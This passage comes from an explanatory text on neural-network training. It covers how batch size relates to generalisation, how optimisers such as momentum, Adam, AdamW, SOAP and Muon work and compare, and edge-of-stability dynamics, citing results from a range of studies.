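Such comparisons are difficult because batch size rarely changes alone. With a fixed number of epochs, a batch of 4,096 makes 32 times fewer steps than a batch of 128. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) made three adjustments to large-batch training, one after another, using SGD with momentum. They first multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. Next they computed batch normalisation over groups of 128 images, as in small-batch training. Finally they extended the schedule until both runs made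 the same number of steps. The table gives validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training) in per cent, and each column after "large batch" includes the changes from the columns before it. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Grouped normalisation | Equal steps |
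|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| C1, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.4 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.5 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

The gap disappeared for F1, C1 and C3, three networks from the original large-batch study. Hoffer and colleagues also found that a run might look finished when it was not, because extra steps at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even while the validation error showed no visible change. The improvement appeared only after they lowered the learning rate.

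Hoffer and colleagues attributed the gap to the small number of steps. In five of the six rows, however, the higher learning rate and grouped normalisation closed more than half of the gap, and the extra steps closed only the rest. The results also don't show that noise is unnecessary, because the repaired large-batch runs had about as much noise per step as the small-batch runs. The covariance of one update is roughly η²Σ/B, so multiplying B by 32 and η by √32 leaves it unchanged. Testing whether noise is necessary requires removing it altogether. McCandlish and colleagues cite a later study by Christopher Shallue and others that found no gap after proper tuning, but another later study still found one after searching for the best learning rate.

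### Full-batch training

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Their full-batch runs computed the gradient over all 50,000 training images at every step. The validation accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training | Epochs | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
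| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| … with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| … with clipping, a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25. This reduces the damage from the sudden spikes in loss that full-batch training produces at useful step sizes. Longer training and clipping recovered about 18 of the 20 missing points, so most of the gap was a failure of optimisation. The last two points have a different cause, since the full-batch run with clipping reached a training loss similar to that of SGD but still misclassified about 6% of held-out images, against about 4% for SGD.

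The gradient penalty comes from earlier theory about steps of finite size. To a good approximation, SGD that goes through m batches per epoch follows the gradient of a modified loss:

L(θ) + (η/4m) Σ_b |g_b|²

where g_b is the gradient on batch b. The average of |g_b|² equals |G|² plus the variance of the batch gradients around G. SGD therefore has a slight preference for weights at which different batches agree about the gradient, and the preference grows with the step size. Full-batch descent penalises only |G|², which vanishes at any minimum.

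Geiping and colleagues added the missing penalty explicitly. They divided the images into groups of 32 and never reshuffled them, so the penalty introduced no randomness. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had most of the penalty's effect.

The training procedure still flipped and cropped the images at random in each epoch. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of the training set in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD on the same copies reached 95.20%. With the same settings, the penalised full-batch method slightly beat SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, but fell half a percentage point short on VGG-16.

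Two smaller tests suggest that randomness itself contributes little. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient gave an accuracy of 61.41% or 79.25%, depending on the type of noise, so neither type replaces small batches. SGD that used the same batches in the same order in every epoch still reached 95.25%. The benefit seems to come from taking many steps on different subsets of the data, together with the penalty on disagreement that results from those steps. These experiments cover only small images and training that repeats the same data hundreds of times, and the full-batch method needed ten times as many passes as SGD.

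### When every batch is new

Language-model pretraining uses so much text that a model trains on most of it only once. The current weights depend only on earlier batches, so a new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, which is the expected loss on new data from the same source. The loss on that batch, measured before the update, is also an unbiased estimate of test loss. In a second pass over the same text, both estimates are biased because the weights have already adapted to the examples.

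In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) analysed a small network that learns to imitate another network from random inputs, each used once. With a very small learning rate, training follows gradient flow on the population loss, so it avoids false minima that exist only because a finite training set is too small. Training can still be slow, because the network spends a long time on a plateau before it begins to resemble its target.

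Memorising examples does not help in a single pass over the data. If the networks in the random-label experiment had been trained on each image only once, they could have done no better than guessing on the next image, and the training loss would have stayed at chance level. Fitting the data is then nearly the same as generalising to new data from the same source, so there is hardly any gap between the two for noise to reduce. Noise can still affect how far the loss falls for a given amount of text, and which of several equally good models training reaches. In practice, fitting and generalising still differ somewhat, because large text collections contain duplicates and fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset.

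If noise lowered the loss in this setting, smaller batches should reach a lower loss when each batch size uses its best learning rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) makes this comparison with 10.4 billion training tokens. The lowest losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens differed by at most 0.001, and the loss for 2 million tokens was within 0.004. The variance of the gradient estimate differs eightfold between the smallest and largest of these batches, but this had almost no effect on the loss. The best learning rate grew roughly as B^0.56, where B is the batch size, so the largest batch needed a rate about 3.2 times that of the smallest.

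Much smaller batches also work, despite a common belief that they make language-model training unstable. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. They tuned the settings of four optimisers separately at each batch size, and all four did best at the smallest. This does not show that noise helped, because the smallest batch also allowed far more training steps, about 1.2 million compared with 286 for the largest.

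Marek and colleagues traced one earlier report of poor small-batch results to a setting in Adam, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Engineers usually fix the number of steps this average covers, so with small batches it covers too few tokens. When the researchers adjusted the setting so that the average covered the same number of tokens at every batch size, batches of 16 and 32 matched batches of 128 and 256.

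Marek and colleagues' larger tests are less conclusive. At 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with a batch of 512. But they tried four learning rates for SGD, while they lacked the resources to tune AdamW and used published settings. At 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rate for every optimiser, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW, and Adam with a batch of one matched AdamW. They also report an argument by Nikhil Vyas and others that small-batch noise helps less in a single epoch than when training repeats the data.

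Large batches are usually used for speed, since many processors can share the work of one step. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which on a large cluster can still mean many millions of tokens. Merrill and colleagues tested a way to save steps while avoiding batches too large for early training. They started training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo with 1,024 documents per batch, then doubled the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. This took 43% fewer steps than a constant batch of 1,024, and after a final phase of falling learning rates the training loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for the constant batch. A constant batch of 4,096 took 75% fewer steps and reached 2.551.

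The constant small batch did best on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tasks, although its training loss was not the lowest. Each schedule was run only once, so this may be due to chance.

The demonstrated benefit of random batches is therefore mainly that they allow far more updates for the same computation, as long as the batch stays below the critical size. Small batches also influence which solution training reaches by favouring weights on which batches agree, and this preference added about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Full-batch training can match SGD on images when it includes that preference explicitly, so good generalisation does not require the randomness itself. In single-pass language-model training, more steps or better tuning could explain any benefit from noise in the comparisons here.

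## Momentum, Adam, Muon and other update rules

Plain SGD multiplies every component of the batch gradient by the same step size. Most training today uses an optimiser that transforms the gradient first. The optimiser may average the gradient over recent steps, rescale it separately for each weight, or treat a layer's weights as a matrix and even out the update across directions. This is mainly meant to reach a given loss in fewer steps, but the choice of optimiser can also affect which of several solutions that fit the training data is reached. In the formulas below, g_t is the batch gradient at step t.

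### Momentum

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients:

m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t

θ ← θ − ηm_t

With the common value β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. Gradient components that keep changing sign largely cancel out, while those that keep the same sign remain. This reduces batch noise and back-and-forth movement along steep directions.

Momentum needs far fewer steps on the earlier loss ½(100a² + b²). Plain gradient descent took 459 steps to reduce both errors to a hundredth of their starting values, and would need about 230 even with the best constant step size. Momentum with β = 81/121 ≈ 0.67 and η = 0.1 takes 45. Plain descent would diverge at that step size, which is five times its stability limit.

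Nesterov momentum, a common variant, uses βm_t + (1 − β)g_t in place of m_t, which gives the newest gradient more weight.

### RMSProp and Adam

Momentum still applies one step size to all weights. RMSProp, which Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012, divides each component by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients:

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

θ ← θ − ηg_t/(√v_t + ε)

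All operations here apply entry by entry, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are around 0.001 now moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are around 10. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) recalls that Tieleman and Hinton described the method as a mini-batch version of using only the gradient's sign.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced, combines this rescaling with momentum:

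m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

m̂_t = m_t/(1 − β₁^t), v̂_t = v_t/(1 − β₂^t)

θ ← θ − ηm̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

The third line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so their early values are too small. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step gives m₁ = 0.1g₁ and v₁ = 0.001g₁², and the size of the uncorrected update would be 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 times η. The correction makes the update η times the sign of the gradient, apart from the effect of ε. The effect of the correction fades as t grows.

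Later steps are shorter when the gradient is noisy. In the earlier one-weight example, the gradients 3 and −1 have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 5, so with one example per batch Adam moves the weight by about η/√5 ≈ 0.45η per step on average.

### Weight decay

In plain SGD, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss produces weight decay, with its strength set by λ. The penalty adds λθ to the gradient g, so the update becomes θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

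This equivalence fails for Adam, because Adam divides the added λθ by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. If the penalty is small compared with the gradient, a weight with gradients around 0.01 decays 100 times as strongly as an equally large weight with gradients around 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this makes the decay stronger for biases and weaker for attention weights, for example. AdamW, by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, applies the decay separately:

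θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%, so a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps. The decay also limits how large weights can grow. Adam's own update rarely exceeds η for long, and the decay removes ηλ|θ| per step, so the two balance by the time |θ| reaches about 1/λ, which is 10 here.

The decay is proportional to the learning rate η, so it weakens as η falls during training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes weakening it faster, so that when η has fallen to half its peak, the decay has fallen to a quarter of its peak instead of half.

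Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested different strengths of weight decay (λ) on a model with 124 million parameters. For AdamW and most other optimisers, λ = 0.5 gave the lowest validation loss in short runs and λ = 0.1 in long ones. Training without weight decay was clearly worse, and for most optimisers the gap grew with the length of the run. Single-pass pretraining leaves little overfitting to prevent, so the benefit probably comes from how smaller weights affect later training steps.

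### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Adam can correct uneven curvature only if the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), where a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2, and training adjusts p and q. The curvature is 50.5 along both p and q, so giving each its own step size hardly helps, even though the curvature is still 100 times greater along a than along b. Shampoo and SOAP use past gradients to estimate directions like a and b, which combine several weights.

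Let W be an m × n weight matrix and G_t its gradient. Shampoo keeps two matrices, L_t for the rows and R_t for the columns:

L_t = L_{t−1} + G_tG_tᵀ, R_t = R_{t−1} + G_tᵀG_t

W ← W − ηL_t^(−1/4) G_t R_t^(−1/4)

L_t and R_t record how large past gradients were and how the entries in different rows or columns varied together. Their inverse fourth roots shrink the update in directions where gradients have been large. Engineers usually replace the sums with running averages.

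SOAP runs Adam in the directions that Shampoo finds:

1. Compute the eigenvectors Q_L of L_t and Q_R of R_t, and rotate the gradient to Q_LᵀG_tQ_R.
2. Apply Adam's rule to the rotated gradient, which gives an update N.
3. Rotate back and apply weight decay: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηQ_L N Q_Rᵀ.

If the eigenvectors happen to be the original coordinate axes, SOAP is identical to AdamW.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, keeps no record of past gradient sizes. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which give the factor by which M stretches each direction. Muon tries to set every non-zero singular value of the momentum matrix to 1, which gives UVᵀ. Computing U and V exactly is slow, so it uses an approximation called a Newton–Schulz iteration:

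1. Update the momentum: M_t = βM_{t−1} + (1 − β)G_t.
2. Divide M_t by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Call the result X.
3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, usually five times. The standard coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
4. Update the weights: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − 0.2η√max(m, n) X.

Step 3 uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Each round leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. The large coefficient a makes small values grow quickly. Five rounds raise 0.001 to about 0.47, whereas the classical iteration, (3s − s³)/2, would raise it only to 0.008. However, the values then fluctuate around 1 instead of converging to it.

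The factor √max(m, n) in step 4 removes the effect of the matrix's shape on the size of the update. The factor 0.2 matches the typical size of AdamW's updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) relates the 0.2 to √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), the typical size of Adam's update, in units of η, when the gradients are pure noise. This is 0.23 for β₁ = 0.9. *AdaMuon* (2025) explains that the scaling lets Muon share a learning-rate schedule with the Adam-type optimiser that trains the remaining weights. These usually include the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), the output layer, the biases and the normalisation weights.

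Jordan's original version of Muon did not apply weight decay to the matrices, but a later version from Moonshot AI did. Semenov and colleagues compared the two on models with 124, 210 and 720 million parameters, and the version with weight decay reached a much lower loss at every size.

### One gradient, three updates

Suppose a layer has four weights and the gradient matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]], where the inner brackets are rows. Apart from the learning rate and the minus sign, the three types of rule turn it into different first updates:

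- Plain gradient descent keeps the proportions, so the diagonal weights move three times as far as the others.
- Adam's first step depends only on the signs and gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]].
- Exact orthogonalisation gives the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The gradient has singular value 4 in the direction (1, 1) and 2 in the direction (1, −1), and setting both to 1 gives the identity.

Muon only approximates the third result. Five rounds of its iteration turn the singular values into 0.69 and 1.11, which gives [[0.90, −0.21], [−0.21, 0.90]]. Shampoo gives exactly the identity if it uses this gradient alone, because GGᵀ has eigenvalues 16 and 4, so the two fourth roots together divide the singular values 4 and 2 by 4 and 2 respectively. Adam's update has singular values 2 and 0, so it makes no change in the direction (1, −1), although the gradient is not zero there.

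Bernstein and Newhouse show that all three rules are steepest descent with different definitions of length. Each chooses the step Δ that minimises

g·Δ + (1/2η)‖Δ‖²

The first term is the predicted change in the loss and the second penalises long steps. With ordinary Euclidean length, the solution is −ηg, which is plain gradient descent. If length means the largest absolute entry, the solution is a multiple of −sign(g). For matrices, if length means the spectral norm (the largest singular value), the solution is a multiple of −UVᵀ.

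The example confirms this. The table shows the predicted decrease in loss when each update is scaled to length 1.

| Definition of length | Gradient direction | Four equal entries | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | **4.47** | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| Largest entry | 6.67 | **8.00** | 6.00 |
| Spectral norm | 5.00 | 4.00 | **6.00** |

Each update is the best under its own definition, so the choice between them depends on which definition suits a neural network. The spectral norm of a weight change limits how far the change can move a layer's output for an input of a given length. For a single linear layer with squared-error loss and fixed-length inputs, Bernstein and Newhouse prove an upper bound on the loss after a step. The bound depends on the step's spectral norm, and the orthogonalised step minimises the bound. The proof does not cover deep networks, so it only motivates using the rule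 there.

The equivalence is exact only without running averages. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that averaging makes the rules more robust to batch noise, but they say its precise role is an open question. They also recommend choosing the definition by a matrix's function as well as its shape. An embedding matrix is used to look up vectors for individual tokens, so it may need a different definition from a hidden layer of the same shape.

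### Memory and computation

These rules store different amounts of extra information for each m × n matrix. The third column gives the amount for a square matrix as a multiple of the number of weights.

| Rule | Extra numbers stored | Square matrix | Main extra work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 0 | none |
| Momentum | mn | 1 | averaging |
| RMSProp | mn | 1 | averaging and division |
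| Adam, AdamW | 2mn | 2 | averaging and division |
| Shampoo, without momentum | m² + n² | 2 | inverse roots of two matrices |
| SOAP | 2mn + 2m² + 2n² | 6 | eigenvectors and rotations |
| Muon | mn | 1 | about 15 matrix multiplications |

Muon's multiplications add relatively less computation when a batch has more tokens. For an n × n matrix, five rounds take about 30n³ arithmetic operations, while computing the gradient from T tokens takes about 6n²T, a ratio of 5n/T. With n = 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens, Muon adds less than 0.1%, but with n = 256 and 4,096 tokens it adds about 31%.

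Large models create a different difficulty because their weights are spread over many processors. AdamW updates each weight separately, so engineers can split its data in any way, but Muon and SOAP need whole matrices. Khona and colleagues therefore assigned each matrix to a single processor and sent out the updated weights while the next forward pass was running.

### Why Adam beats SGD on language models

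On image classifiers, Adam and SGD often reach similar training losses, but on language models Adam usually does much better. Batch noise cannot be the main cause, because the gap remained in earlier experiments with full-batch gradients, which Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) cite in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. This counts against one early explanation, that text produces noisier gradients with more extreme values.

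They argue that rare tokens cause the problem. The k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large share of any text. In their simplified model, each class k has its own weight w_k and contributes π_k × ½w_k² to the loss, where π_k is the class's frequency. Gradient descent multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k at each step. With η = 1/π₁, the most common class is learned in one step, while a class 1,000 times rarer needs about 4,600 steps to shrink its weight to a hundredth of its initial value. A much larger η would make the most common class diverge. An update that uses only the sign of the gradient does not depend on π_k.

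To test this explanation, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and split the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on every group. They also created an imbalanced version of MNIST by adding about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by stamping barcodes on copies of existing images. Gradient descent learned the ten original classes but almost nothing about the new ones, which made up half the data. Adam learned both sets of classes. On the original MNIST, both methods drove the loss to zero.

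Three further results support the explanation. A ResNet-18 showed no gap between Adam and SGD on a balanced part of ImageNet, but did when the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD. On the last layer of a small transformer, sign descent performed about as well as Adam, while rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less. Changing the update's direction therefore seems to matter more than changing its overall length.

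A second explanation is uneven curvature. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) lists it among the competing explanations under the name "Hessian heterogeneity". Yushun Zhang and others proposed in 2024 that curvature differs much more between groups of weights in transformers than in convolutional networks. SGD's step size must then be small enough for the most curved group, which slows the others.

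The two accounts are partly compatible, because rare tokens can cause uneven curvature. Kunstner and colleagues found this in a linear classifier. Once the classifier starts to predict a class correctly, the curvature for that class's weights comes mainly from examples of the class, so it is roughly proportional to the class's frequency. The gradient is also smaller for rarer classes, so dividing by its size, as Adam does, is similar to dividing by the curvature, as Newton's method does.

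Rare tokens alone do not produce the gap between SGD and Adam. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) repeated the comparison by token frequency with small and large batches. The data were equally imbalanced, but small-batch SGD had no particular difficulty, while large-batch SGD fell behind Adam on common as well as rare tokens. This agrees with Marek and colleagues' finding that SGD with one sequence per batch could match AdamW. Small batches allow more steps, which the slow-learning classes in Kunstner and colleagues' model need. Kunstner and colleagues also say that imbalance is probably not the only cause.

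Another possible contributing factor, suggested by Bernstein and Newhouse, is that sign-based methods update every layer's matrix by a similar amount. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that gradient sizes vary widely between layers in large language models. The experiment that rescaled the whole gradient does not rule this out, because it did not rescale the layers separately.

### Comparing optimisers fairly

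Papers often claim that their new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that poorly tuned AdamW baselines explained much of the reported speedups. On a model with about 100 million parameters, they doubled AdamW's speed just by tuning the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe.

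The study compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. For models up to 520 million parameters, the researchers tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change gave a clear improvement. They extrapolated the settings for the largest model from these results. An optimiser's speed-up is how many times as much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

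No alternative achieved more than a 1.4-times speed-up over AdamW. The matrix-based methods Muon, SOAP and Kron were the fastest, with speed-ups of about 1.3 times on the smaller models, but at 1.2 billion parameters the speed-ups from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times. Muon's average score on ten question-answering and reasoning tests was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. Muon did best with less data per parameter, and SOAP overtook it with more.

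Wen and colleagues also found that copying settings from one optimiser to another makes comparisons unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, which updates each weight by the sign of an averaged gradient, but about 0.1 for AdamW. Loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so a comparison made before the end of training could rank the optimisers wrongly.

Semenov and colleagues reached a different ranking in a study of 2,900 training runs. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best at 720 million parameters with batches of 1 million tokens. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, and MARS reduces noise in the gradient estimate. SOAP beat AdamW in shorter runs but fell behind in the longest. Muon with weight decay performed well at every scale but did not rank first at the largest.

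Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with smaller batches, where methods that reduce noise help more. They also tried lower learning rates for their larger models and did not tune Muon's learning rate separately for embeddings and matrices.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, found larger gains in over 250 runs with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that AdamW would need more data to match the other optimisers, by a factor of 2.08 for Muon and 2.57 for SOAP on OLMo-type models, and 1.41 for Muon and 1.75 for SOAP on Llama-type models. They adjusted the learning rate for each model size but tuned the other settings only on the 50-million-parameter model, so their baselines were less thoroughly tuned than those of Wen and colleagues.

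When Volkova and colleagues measured training time instead of data for the OLMo-type models, SOAP's factor dropped from 2.57 to 1.44 and Muon's from 2.08 to 1.01. The 1.01 figure understates Muon's advantage, because in the same fit Muon also behaved like a model 22% larger. They warn that these figures depend heavily on the software and hardware. They also showed that fitting a separate scaling law for each optimiser gives unstable results. Wen and colleagues' prediction that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters is therefore weak, because it relied on separate fits.

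Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) separated data from time more directly in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*. They trained two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and an image transformer with 2.7 million parameters, all on a single A100 graphics processor. They trained the image transformer on two versions of CIFAR-100, one balanced and one in which the largest class had about 100 times as many images as the smallest. For each task, they tried 23 configurations of each optimiser, then ran the best configuration of each with five random seeds.

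With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 matched pairs. The average reduction was 4.8% and 7.0% on the two language models, 11.5% on the balanced images and 26.0% on the imbalanced ones. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. AdamW's average validation loss over the run was 7.0% lower for the smaller language model and 3.4% lower for the larger one. By the end of the time limit, the difference for the larger model had shrunk to 0.7%, which could be due to chance.

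Muon's optimiser step took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. The models were narrow and each language batch had only 4,096 tokens, so the 5n/T estimate above predicts a considerable overhead, although less than Akhtar and colleagues measured. They did not time the Newton–Schulz iteration separately. Poor tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. With one randomly chosen configuration instead of the best of the 23, the average validation loss over the run was 13.7% higher for Muon and 7.5% higher for AdamW.

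Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the largest of these comparisons, using mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They trained one model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 3 trillion tokens. When both optimisers used batches of 25 million tokens, the Muon model reached a lower training loss than the AdamW model and scored higher on mathematics (82.5 against 79.7), while their coding averages were nearly identical (62.23 and 62.22).

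Khona and colleagues trained a second model, with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active), on 1 trillion tokens, and gave Muon twice AdamW's batch size. Muon still reached a lower loss, and it scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The runs differed in more than the optimiser, because only the larger-batch runs increased the batch size gradually at the start.

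In tests with batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and SOAP remained stable while AdamW deteriorated. Khona and colleagues suspect that AdamW's estimates of gradient size become unreliable when very large batches leave little noise, but they did not test this. SOAP first had to be changed, because the standard version updates its directions only about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient, which made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge with large batches. Updating at every step with the newest gradient fixed this. With a further change to how it estimates L and R, SOAP slightly outperformed Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model.

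Khona and colleagues scaled the updates to the same typical size and used the same learning rate for every optimiser, rather than tuning each one separately. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be fair. Even so, Muon still clearly reaches a lower training loss than AdamW at tens of billions of parameters with very large batches. In most of the studies, matrix-based optimisers also need less data than AdamW, but the size of the benefit depends on the batch size, the tuning and whether it is measured in tokens or hours.

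The evidence on fine-tuning is more limited. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten. Muon reached a slightly lower validation loss on all four, but the models trained with each optimizer gave about equally good answers.

### What developers use

AdamW was the standard optimiser for language models until 2025. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released that year, as the notable exception among large models at the time. Moonshot AI trained it with MuonClip, a variant of Muon that also limits the size of attention scores. The company had trained its smaller Moonlight model with Muon earlier that year.

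Several other Chinese developers of open-weight models have since switched to Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Zhipu AI used it to pretrain GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. Citing the developers' reports, *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the scaling factor as 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4. However, NVIDIA trained the original version of its open 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model with AdamW.

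Developers of closed models seldom disclose their optimisers, so outsiders can't tell how common Muon is among the most capable systems. Developers who use Muon normally still train some weights with AdamW. In the two small language models of Akhtar and colleagues, AdamW trained 73% and 58% of the parameters, mostly embeddings. AdamW's share is much smaller in large models, where the hidden matrices contain most of the weights.

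## Step size and training at the limit of stability

All of these optimisers multiply their update by a learning rate η, which engineers usually choose by trying several values. Larger steps train faster up to a point, beyond which training diverges. The descent lemma guarantees a falling loss only while the curvature stays below 2/η, but successful runs of full-batch gradient descent on ordinary networks spend much of their time at or slightly above that limit.

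### The stability threshold

On the parabola ½Sx², each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, gradient descent diverges if S is above 20. At S = 15 the factor is −0.5, so x shrinks towards zero. At S = 25 it is −1.5, and after ten steps x is about 58 times as large as at the start.

With many weights, training on a quadratic loss diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η. Stability therefore depends on the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

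The threshold also limits where gradient descent can settle. With η = 0.2 the threshold is 10, so in the earlier two-weight network gradient descent can settle at (√2, √2), where the sharpness is 4, but not at (4, 0.5), where it is 16.25. Of the positive solutions, only those with w₁ between about 0.65 and 3.10 are stable.

Suppose training starts beside the unstable solution, at (4, 0.51), where the loss is only 0.0008. The prediction error changes sign at every step and at first grows by a factor of about 2.25 each time. After seven steps the loss has reached 18. On a parabola the loss would keep growing, but here the large jumps also shrink w₁, which lowers the curvature, and the weights settle near (1.25, 1.60), where the sharpness is 4.1. In 2020, Aitor Lewkowycz and others saw such jumps to flatter regions in real networks and called them catapults.

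The example is unrealistic in that its final sharpness is far below the limit of 10. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that two-layer networks and matrix factorisation often have a similar gap, whereas deep networks finish training with a sharpness just below the limit of 2/η. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent also finishes near the limit, and proved why this happens within a large local region.

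### Sharpness in real networks

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of many networks during full-batch training. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, its threshold was 200, and training went as follows:

1. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.
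2. The weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola. For about 200 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably, and the loss kept falling.
3. Around step 215 after the crossing, the loss spiked. It then came down again and fell unevenly for the rest of training, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

They named this last regime the edge of stability. It also appeared in ten other small image networks, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the higher threshold for that method, which is 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) for the form of momentum given earlier, or 38/η when β = 0.9.

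Engineers could avoid the edge of stability by taking small enough steps, but training would be very slow. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues numerically followed the gradient flow of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy. With η = 0.16, it took 329 steps. The stability threshold for sharpness at that learning rate is 12.5, so the faster run must have gone through much flatter regions than the gradient flow did.

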